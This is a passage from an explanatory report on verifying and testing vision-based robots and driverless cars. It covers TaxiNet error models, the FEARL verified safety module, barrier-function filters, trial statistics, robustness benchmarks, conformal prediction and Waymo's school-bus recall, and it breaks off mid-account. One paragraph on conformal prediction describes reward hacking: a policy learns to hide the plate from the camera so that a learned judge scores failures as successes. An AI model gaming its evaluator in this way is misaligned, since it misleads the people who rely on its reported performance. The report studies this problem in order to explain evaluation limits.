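The proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image in the generator's range. This showed that a rival version of the generator seemed to draw only the gaps between centre-line dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered a runway with a dash in view. But the measure compares the generator only with its own training images, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to later work. They also narrowed the range of the latents from ±1 to ±0.8 after finding that the generator drew strange artefacts near the limits. That was reasonable, but it means that the verified conditions depend partly on what the generator draws well.

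Later researchers disagree about whether to keep the latents. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that the latents have no physical meaning, so engineers have to give them wide ranges and the verifier has to handle images that no camera would take. They removed the latents and trained the generator to produce images that lead to the same control action as the real ones. This made the computed bounds between 1.9 and 69 times narrower on four other control tasks. However, each state now has exactly one image, so the model leaves out variation in light. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) kept the latents but tied each to a physical quantity such as lighting. Their smallest model, with 50,000 parameters, was more accurate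 on taxiing images held back from training than the 2021 generator, with 2.76 million.

Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle, rather than repeating the taxiing proof. With an existing GAN standing in for the camera, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided. The new method decided all 10,000 cells of starting states in 1,043 hours of GPU time, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464.

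Akinwande and colleagues also found that more accurate vision can be harder to verify. With their own image model and ten GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells for a convolutional network that misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average, but only 10 for a larger attention-based network with an error of 0.17 metres. VLAs also rely on attention and are far larger. The researchers state that no formal guarantee relates their image model to the camera it replaces.

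### Counting the network's errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed Boeing's own TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They made no attempt to model the pictures. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions, supplied by their industrial partner, and counted its errors. For the heading, sorted into three classes, the counts were:

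| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities. When the aircraft is heading straight, the estimate is correct 67.5% of the time and "left" 30.4% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues did the same for the position, which they sorted into five strips. These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain. At every step, the chain draws an estimate at random, the controller chooses left, straight or right, and a simple motion model moves the aircraft. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the centre line.

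The published probabilities are enough to work out the first two steps by hand. An aircraft that is centred and heading straight has a 27% probability of turning right unnecessarily, mostly because TaxiNet mistakes straight for left. After that, it has a 3.7% probability of turning right again, which takes it past the 35-degree limit in this model. The risk of this happening within two steps is therefore about 1%. The calculation shows how the method converts perception errors into a risk for the whole system, but it doesn't predict the risk for a real aircraft, because the model has only three headings and a second turn in the same direction breaks the limit. PRISM does this calculation for 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

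Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a correction. They extracted rules from TaxiNet's internal values that tend to apply when its estimates are wrong. If an image triggers such a rule, the system takes another picture, and after several failures in a row it stops. About 82% of the images triggered no rule, and TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 76% of these, compared with 70% without the rules. The computed risk also fell. Interpreting the network's internals was therefore modestly useful, although the rules do not explain the errors. The table of counts is more helpful to developers because it shows that TaxiNet does worse when the aircraft is heading right, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect is related to the camera's position.

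All of this makes the strong assumption that the test images are independent draws from the same distribution that the aircraft will meet in use. Low sun that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next one too, so errors come in clusters and taking another picture helps less than the model predicts. The zero in the table is also only an estimate from 2,101 images, and the true error rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the overall risk, but they left out errors that did not appear in the test images, and their computation could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

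Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both would give 73%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate error model for each condition and derive a bound on the risk that holds for any order of conditions.

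Somebody still has to list the conditions in advance. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) deal with a new environment by collecting data there and computing the probability that its error rates lie within the ranges of the original model. Their guarantee has two parts. With probability $1-\gamma$ the original model still applies, and if it does, a run is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$. They have tried this only on a synthetic task and a simple simulated car.

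### FEARL: verifying only the part that chooses the action

Both approaches need a model of what the camera and the network produce. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids the need for one by taking the camera out of the safety argument. Its design, FEARL, splits the policy into two modules.

The first, the Controller, is a large network that reads the image and the instruction and compresses them into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The second, the Safety module, receives this vector together with readings from simple sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) or the robot's position, and chooses the action. It has just two layers of 32 units. Only this module has to be verified, against rules of the form

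$$s\in R\ \Rightarrow\ \text{action}\notin A_{\text{unsafe}}(R)\quad\text{for every context } z\in[-1,1]^d,$$

where $s$ stands for the sensor readings and $R$ for a range of them. One of the rules for an indoor robot forbids driving forward when the three front rays all measure less than 0.2 metres. Because the rule must hold for every possible context vector, it does not matter how badly the Controller misreads the image. It also means that engineers can retrain the Controller without having to verify the Safety module again, provided they leave the latter's weights alone. That is a real advantage for corrections.

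The verifier, ε-ProVe, divides the Safety module's input space into boxes, uses sampling to look for violations, and certifies the boxes where it finds none. In the simulated experiments, Corsi and colleagues set it so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume violates a rule. Outside the certified volume, they rely on a safety filter. The table gives the simulation results, with arrows showing the change when the filter is switched on.

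| Task | Certified volume | Success | Violations | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom Controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, VLA as Controller | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

A version of the indoor policy then drove a real wheeled robot 18 times with the filter and 18 times without it. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of the runs either way. It collided in 27.8% of the runs without the filter and in none with it. Because there were only 18 filtered runs, the true collision rate with the filter could still be as high as 15%.

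The guarantee also depends on the sensors. The eleven rays are 18 degrees apart, so at a distance of 0.2 metres they leave gaps of about 6 centimetres, wide enough to miss a thin chair leg. On the real robot, a ray without a valid reading counts as 3 metres of free space. A polished surface that reflects the beam away could therefore register as an open path, and the robot could drive into it even though the Safety module followed all its rules.

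Some requirements cannot be verified from range readings alone, even perfect ones. Corsi and colleagues mention that a robot should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table, which requires recognising the cup as glass. On an airfield, the line at which an aircraft must stop before entering a runway is flat paint, so a range sensor cannot detect it. A kitchen robot's range sensor can measure the distance to a bowl, but not whether the bowl has just held raw chicken. To verify that a system meets requirements like these, the argument has to include the camera.

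### Safety filters and the barrier condition

FEARL's indoor robot moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second, so a rule about the next action is enough to stop it in time. A faster robot has to start braking earlier. Control engineers handle this with a control barrier function $h$, which is zero or positive in the states that the robot may enter. For a robot driving at speed $v$ towards a wall at distance $d$, with a maximum braking rate $a$, a suitable function is

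$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The second term is the stopping distance. At 2 m/s, with 2 m/s² of braking, the robot needs 1 metre. It must keep $h\ge0$ at all times, and the barrier condition ensures this by limiting how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If $u$ is the acceleration that the policy proposes, then $\dot h=-v-vu/a$, and the condition becomes $u\le a(\alpha h/v-1)$. For the robot above, with $\alpha=1$ per second, this gives:

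| Distance to wall | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter lets the policy's action through if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does. It doesn't need access to the policy's weights, but it needs correct values for $d$, $v$ and $a$. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 metres to stop. A filter that still assumes 2 m/s² may not brake until the wall is 1 metre away, and the robot then hits it at 1.4 m/s. Wan and colleagues likewise note that formal checks in general hold only if the criteria, the state estimates and the assumed dynamics are right.

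It is harder to write down $h$ for a walking robot or an arm with seven joints, so researchers train a network to represent it, penalising violations of the barrier condition at sampled states. Manganaris and colleagues count such learned certificates as a separate research field. A network that satisfies the condition at every sample can still violate it at states between the samples, and the filter may then run out of safe actions.

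Suppose the learned function underestimates the stopping distance by 20%, so that $\hat h=d-0.8\,v^2/(2a)$. At 2 m/s and 0.8 metres from the wall, $\hat h$ is zero, which still counts as safe. But even full braking gives $\dot{\hat h}=-v+0.8v=-0.4$ m/s, which violates the condition, and the robot hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. Verifying the function requires searching the entire supposedly safe set for states like this one, where no available action satisfies the condition, and confirming that the set contains no collisions. Verifiers run this kind of search on the cersyve problems, and it has the same limits here.

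### What a verified filter leaves open

For a requirement such as "never hit a wall", verifying a filter is probably a better use of effort than verifying the policy, provided the sensors are good and the model of the brakes is correct. The filter prevents collisions however bad the policy is, it is much simpler than a VLA, and it stays valid when engineers retrain the policy.

But the filter cannot ensure that the robot completes its task, since a robot that never moves would satisfy all the indoor rules. On the real robot, the filter prevented every collision but did not raise the success rate. In simulation with the VLA, it eliminated violations in 2.7% of runs, but success fell by 12 percentage points, so it must also have caused many runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Corsi and colleagues' description of the disruption as small fits the share of actions replaced, but not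 this drop in success. They explain that the replacement action is not necessarily the best one for the task, even if it is close to the original.

Stopping is not always safe either, for instance when an aircraft is standing on a runway where another is about to land.

Corsi and colleagues want verification before release to be the main safeguard, with the filter only as a fallback. However, they verify the Safety module against the same kind of rule that the filter enforces, so a larger certified volume only means that the filter intervenes less often. A robot told to go to the red circle could drive to the blue one without breaking any rule. Corsi and colleagues could find out whether it went to the right place only by running it and counting how often it did.

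## Testing robot arms that perform many tasks

Nobody has proved that a general-purpose robot arm will complete a given task, such as putting a bowl on a plate, so developers run the arm and count how often it succeeds. The value of that count depends on how many runs they do, how they choose the starting states and who defines success. The Toyota Research Institute took unusual care over all three in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025). It tested policies for a pair of tabletop arms in 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

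The researchers wanted to know whether a policy learns a task better after training on many others. They trained a network they call a large behavior model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including their own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks. The network takes camera images, the positions of the robot's hands and a written instruction, and plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time. They compared three policies with the same network design: the pretrained network as it was, the pretrained network after further training on a single task (fine-tuning), and a network trained from scratch on that task alone.

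### Blind trials from matched starting states

A real trial went like this:

1. The operator saw a picture of the desired starting state laid over the live camera image, and moved the objects until the two matched.
2. One of the policies ran. The operator did not know which.
3. The operator stopped the run when the robot succeeded, became dangerous or got stuck, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it had grasped the apple.
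4. The operator restored the starting state and repeated the run with the other policies, in random order.

Each policy had 50 such runs per task and condition on the real robots, and 200 in simulation. Operators don't know which policy is running, so they can't give their favourite a little more time. The random order keeps a change in daylight from favouring one policy, and the matched starting states keep any policy from getting easier layouts.

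A separate group rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts, some of them from earlier rounds of testing, and disagreed with the operators about success in 2.3% of cases. That hardly matters for a policy that succeeds about half the time, the difficulty the researchers aimed for, but at the same rate, disagreements would outnumber failures for a policy that fails once in 100 runs.

Barreiros and colleagues compared policies in pairs using a sequential test, which checks the paired results one by one and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The test limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%. Comparing three policies requires three tests, so each has a stricter limit of about 1.7%. These limits apply to each task separately, so a few false differences may still turn up across many tasks.

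Fine-tuned policies performed better overall than single-task policies, both in simulation and on the real robots. When the task was to put a kiwi in the centre of the table, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 41 of 50 real runs and the single-task policy in 22. In simulation, fine-tuned policies were measurably better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 under distribution shift, when lighting, textures and cameras were changed. They matched single-task policies with a third to a fifth of the demonstrations. On the task of setting a breakfast tray, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations got further than a single-task policy trained on all of them, which never finished the tray.

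Without fine-tuning, the pretrained network did no better than the single-task policies in simulation, and worse on the real robots under normal conditions. So the good results come from several specialized policies, each with its own weights, rather than from one policy that can do everything.

### How much 50 runs can establish

Suppose an arm puts the bowl on the plate in 45 of 50 runs. Its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. If the true rate were 78%, the arm would still succeed in 45 or more runs about one time in 40, and if it were 97%, the arm would succeed in 45 or fewer about as often.

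A run of successes without any failure is easier to analyse. If a robot fails with probability $\epsilon$, it gets through $N$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-\epsilon)^N$. After $N$ clean runs, testers can therefore claim that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^N.$$

*Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (Benton, Solowjow and Akella, 2023) uses this result to verify behaviours that a language model assembles from simpler movements. For $N=300$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the confidence is 95%. Reaching that confidence takes about $3/\epsilon$ runs without a failure, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

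Comparing two policies takes many more runs. To tell success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each policy needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 comes from allowing a 5% risk of a false difference, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 90% and 94%, $n$ is about 720. With 50 runs each, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 11%. Using the same starting states for both policies reduces these numbers if both tend to fail on the same difficult layouts.

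In one Toyota task, turning a mug the right way up, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 44 of 50 runs and the single-task policy in 42. If the true rates were 88% and 84%, detecting the difference would take nearly 1,200 runs of each policy. Fifty runs of each are enough to detect a gap as large as 50% versus 76%. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they use too few runs.

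The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and its software would have to stay the same throughout.

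### What happens when the camera moves

Like the error counts for TaxiNet, these figures hold only if the test runs are independent draws from the conditions in which the robot will work. Suppose an arm always fails when low sun falls on the plate, which happens at 10% of meals but never in the laboratory. It could pass all 300 laboratory runs and still fail at one meal in ten. Also, 300 runs at one table on one afternoon sample only one table and one afternoon's weather.

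In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for the simulated household tasks of LIBERO. They tested ten openly available VLAs, varying one factor at a time: the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the object layout. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the VLAs.

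| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Camera viewpoint | Arm's starting position | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 |
| Same, without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 67.7 |

The standard score predicts the other scores poorly. π0-fast has the lowest standard score of the four models but performs best when the camera is moved. The wrist camera helps OpenVLA-OFT a lot in this test, probably because its view of the gripper stays the same when the other camera moves.

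Changing the wording of the instruction did less harm, but Fei and colleagues found a worrying reason for this. The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, had learned to infer the task from the scene, which can earn a high score on the standard test. When they deleted the instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object.

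Newer policies do better, but the improvement is uneven. According to *StarVLA-α* (2026), the official rules of LIBERO-Plus allow training only on standard LIBERO data, so the score measures how well a policy transfers to changed conditions. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6% for π0.5, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a new policy. The ΔWAM policy succeeds in 96.2% of runs with a changed starting position, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. The new policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* drops to 9.8% when the camera moves.

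*RoboSeed* (2026) illustrates how a test can answer a narrow question precisely. A policy called ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO, with 50 runs on each task. Pooling the benchmark's 40 tasks gives a confidence interval of less than one percentage point either way. On LIBERO-Plus, the same weights scored 80.03% overall, 65.67% with new viewpoints and 60.77% with new starting positions. More runs of the standard test would have narrowed the interval further without revealing these lower scores.

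### Blind comparisons in many places

Testers can also cover a wider range of conditions by working in many places. In Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues' *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks for one type of robot arm. A central server assigned each evaluator two of seven policies without identifying them. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting states, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and said which was better and why.

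The usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets the probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B at

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

With a difference of 1, evaluators prefer A about 73% of the time. But the model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, and a task that is trivial or impossible for both policies reveals little about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for task difficulty and for policies that are good at particular kinds of task. They also ran every policy on every task to produce a reference ranking. After 612 comparisons, their ranking was closer to this reference than the ranking from conventional testing at one site.

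In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to four types of robot and 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, with 5,699 comparisons. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents without task-specific training, and the agents did about as well as the VLAs. In a separate test, they fine-tuned each VLA on the same 100 demonstrations per task. The resulting rankings agreed little between robots, scoring only 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical). Rankings from before fine-tuning also poorly predicted those after it. A buyer therefore can't assume that the best policy on one arm will be the best on another, or will remain the best after fine-tuning.

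A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the policies is good enough. On a humanoid robot, the policies' average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, so they could be ranked, but none of them completed any of the five tasks or met the specification.

### Simulators, generated video and learned judges

Nguyen and colleagues employ up to 30 full-time operators, which helps explain why developers look for substitutes for people. *No Free Checker*, a survey by Wan and colleagues of ways to judge robot behaviour, compares the options by availability, meaning how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are, and credibility, meaning how much a high score reveals about the task. People are slow and expensive, but they can judge almost any task directly. Written rules are easy to apply once someone has measured the state of the scene. Learned judges need only images. A policy's own uncertainty takes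 very little effort to obtain, but it describes the policy rather than the scene. Wan and colleagues find that credibility tends to fall as availability rises. LIBERO's goal predicates are an exception, since they are easy to apply and use the exact positions of objects, but this is possible only because the objects are simulated.

Simulators replace the robot and its surroundings. Barreiros and colleagues could compare them with reality on two tasks for which the results differed widely. The simulator stops each run after a fixed time, while human operators let the robot recover from mistakes, so the researchers also recalculated the real-world results using the simulator's time limit.

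| Task and policy | Simulator | Real robot | Real robot, simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, single-task | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi, fine-tuned | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| Mug, single-task | 37.5% | 84% | 46% |
| Mug, fine-tuned | 46.5% | 88% | 50% |

For the mug, the time limit accounts for most of the gap. The two tests in effect used different specifications, and only one required speed. The kiwi results are harder to explain. Fine-tuning appeared useless in the simulator but nearly doubled the success rate on the real robot. In simulation, the fine-tuned policy often paused at the start or did the wrong task. The pauses almost disappeared on the real robot, and Barreiros and colleagues still don't know why.

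Another substitute is a world model, a network that generates the video the robot's cameras would record if it carried out the policy's actions. An evaluator then has to judge whether the task succeeded in the video and whether the real run would have ended the same way. If a bowl stays in the gripper in the video but would have slipped out in reality, the policy looks better than it is. Wan and colleagues describe VeoEval, in which people still score the generated runs, and GigaWorld-1, in which a model learns to reproduce people's ratings.

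Learned success judges replace the person by using images from a run to classify whether the robot completed the task. Suppose a judge passes 95% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. A policy with a true success rate of 60% gets a score of $0.95\times60+0.10\times40=61\%$, which is nearly right, but a policy with a true rate of 20% gets 27%. Testers can correct for these errors if they know both error rates and the rates stay the same for the next policy. Other models are designed to predict failure during a run, and some read the policy's internal activations, as in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026).

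### Conformal prediction and how training breaks it

Conformal prediction adds an error margin to the predictions of any such model. Suppose a model predicts, partway through a run, how much room the gripper will leave when it passes a glass. Testers take 99 recorded runs that were not used to train the model and measure how much it overestimated the clearance in each. They sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 2 centimetres, they subtract 2 centimetres from every later prediction, so a predicted clearance of 5 centimetres becomes "at least 3 centimetres". For a new run, the corrected prediction is true with a probability of at least 95%.

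This works even if the model is poor, although the margin will then be large. If all orderings of the 100 runs (the 99 old ones and the new one) are equally probable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. With $n$ recorded runs and an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, the margin is the recorded error with rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.

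Exchangeability is the condition that all orderings are equally probable. It fails if someone moves the camera after the 99 runs, because the new run then differs systematically from the old ones. Even when it holds, the 95% is an average over runs, so the statement could be wrong most of the time for one awkward layout and still be right often enough on other layouts to keep the average at 95%.

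Exchangeability also fails when the robot uses the predictions to choose its actions. A robot might consider ten movements and pick the one with the largest predicted clearance. If each prediction has an independent 5% chance of being off by more than its margin of error, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten is. The robot also picks movements with overestimated clearance more often than it would by chance, because the overestimate makes them look better.

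Training a policy to score well has the same effect, repeated over many updates. The policy learns whatever raises the score, including behaviour that only looks successful, such as holding the bowl where it hides the plate from the camera. This is called reward hacking. In the learned judge example, suppose the true success rate is still 60% after training, but the judge now passes 50% of the failed runs instead of 10%. The score rises from 61% to 77%, although the robot is no better at the task. To restore the guarantee, testers have to calibrate again on new runs of the trained policy, whose outcomes they have checked some other way, and repeat this after further training.

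### Test results belong to one version

The statistics for real trials have a similar limit. Barreiros and colleagues write the chance of success after training on a given dataset as

$$p(\text{success}\mid\text{dataset})=\int p_{\text{eval}}(\text{success}\mid w)\,p_{\text{train}}(w\mid\text{dataset})\,dw,$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights. Training involves randomness, so repeating it on the same data produces different weights. Their confidence intervals cover the first factor, the performance of one set of weights, but not the variation from one training run to the next.

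After the trials, the researchers discovered that their code had scaled some of the pretraining data with values meant for a different data source. Correcting the mistake meant training a new network, and the real trials had tested only the old one. Repeating them would have cost too much, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison in simulation. The corrected network performed about the same under normal conditions and better under changed ones. This result is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the original trials.

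Even routine fine-tuning caused a regression on the simulated task of turning a cup upside down, where the single-task policy succeeded in 68.5% of runs and the fine-tuned policy in only 33.5%. In 89 of 200 runs, the fine-tuned policy never moved the arm from its starting position. Barreiros and colleagues suspected that the cause was the demonstrations, some of which begin with the arm standing still because the operator hesitated or the control software was slow to load. They removed these idle frames from the pretraining data and trained again. The new policies started moving promptly, which supports the explanation. But before fine-tuning, the new pretrained network more often carried out a task that nobody had asked for, and single-task policies now beat it on 6 of 16 tasks instead of 3. The researchers used the suspected cause to decide what to change, but they needed new trials to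 discover the side effects.

How much engineers must retest depends on what the correction changes. If they add a hand-written rule that the gripper may open only near the plate, they can search the recorded runs for those in which the rule would have kept the gripper closed. The other runs remain valid evidence. If they retrain the robot instead, they can't assume that any of the old runs are still valid.

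Suppose an arm performs 20 tasks with a success rate of about 90% each, and engineers retrain it to correct an error in one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 80% on any given task, they need about 200 runs of the new version on that task and as many of the old one. Testing the new version on all 20 tasks takes 4,000 runs, or 200 hours at three minutes each. At the 5% significance level, an average of one task will appear to have changed even if none has. Testing only the corrected task takes 10 hours but would miss regressions in the other 19. Engineers could run all 20 tasks in simulation first and save the real trials for those whose results change, but simulation can miss real changes. In the kiwi task, a change that nearly doubled success on the real robot showed no benefit in simulation.

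## Correcting robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, released a new version of its driving software in August 2025. Some of its cars then began stopping for school buses but driving on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo found a cause within weeks and had updated every affected car by 17 November, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was investigating whether the correction had worked.

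The specification is unusually clear for a robot. An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and Texas law requires other drivers to stop and remain stopped. The second half of that rule fits in one line of temporal logic:

$$\Box\big(\text{StoppedForBus}\to(\text{Stationary}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{SignalsOff})\big)$$

### How an update made an old feature dangerous

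Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer reports a defect. Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. The August release changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The failure then went like this:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
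2. Using the new predictions, the software classified the car as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. Clearing the way took precedence over staying put.
4. The car drove on while the signals were still on.

Earlier versions of the software had the same features, but according to Waymo the behaviour appeared only with the August release. It was therefore a regression, caused by an interaction between two components.

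As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car moves out of the way whenever its software puts the probability that it is blocking a priority vehicle above 50%. For a car waiting near a stopped school bus, the old prediction method gave 30% and the new one gives 60%. The new method could still be more accurate in traffic overall, so engineers who tested it alone would see an improvement, and engineers who tested the priority feature alone would see no change. They would find the regression only by testing both together with a school bus in the scene.

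Engineers could correct this by returning to the old prediction method, but they would lose whatever the new one does better. They could also raise the threshold, at the risk of leaving a car in an ambulance's way. Waymo instead changed the order of priorities, so that clearing the way no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This is a sensible correction because it should work whatever the prediction method outputs, although the software still has to recognise that the signals are on.

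Waymo does not say in the filing whether the prediction method was learned or whether the correction involved any retraining, which limits what the case can show about learned robots. In the blog post *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, writes that he would expect a system trained end to end to have trouble with rare situations that have their own traffic rules. He does not claim that this was the cause. Two hand-written components can interact in the same way, but it is harder to predict which situations a new version of a learned component will treat differently.

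The fault was also rare enough for ordinary test driving to miss. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gives for the fleet, this is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a test drive of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8% chance of producing one. Tests that included a stopped school bus in every run would probably have found the fault much sooner.

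Koopman also points out that if the failures were new in autumn 2025, the safe miles driven before then did not predict them, because those miles were driven with different software. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July, a month before the release.

### The hotfix and the recall

The first event Waymo attributes to the fault took place on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation.

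NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on the same day. A car coming from a side street stopped beside a bus, drove around its front near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. It is unclear whether the two descriptions refer to the same event. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. It considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

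Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. On 30 October, an internal committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, an update outside the usual schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, together with other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. The company told NHTSA that validation had been successful, but its filing contains no details of the tests. Because Waymo released several changes together, it would be hard to tell from later incident counts which had helped.

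On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo about a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas. According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the district had documented 19 violations and wanted Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. She asked whether Waymo would do so, whether it had fixed the problem, and whether it planned a recall.

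Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. All 3,067 vehicles had received the new software more than three weeks earlier, so the recall itself changed none of them. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. Waymo did not stop driving at school times, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes its answer to the district as a flat refusal.

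Some early complaints about the fix are weak evidence against it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district wrote of five violations after 5 November, when Waymo sent it a letter of reassurance about software updates. But 5 November was the first day of a 12-day installation, so the cars involved may not have had the fix yet.

The reports did continue once the installation was complete, though. A district spokesperson counted a 20th citation by 1 December, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. (Education Week (2026) gives 23.)

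Austin's figures up to January are compatible with a fix that did nothing and with one that cut the rate of violations substantially. The school district documented 19 violations in about 14 weeks of school, then five more in about five weeks of school. By a rough calculation, an unchanged rate would produce about seven violations on average in those five weeks, and five or fewer about 30% of the time.

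### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 23 January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. This independent agency looks for the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the Austin events.

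At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction to pick up children. It had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction, and this is what followed:

1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.
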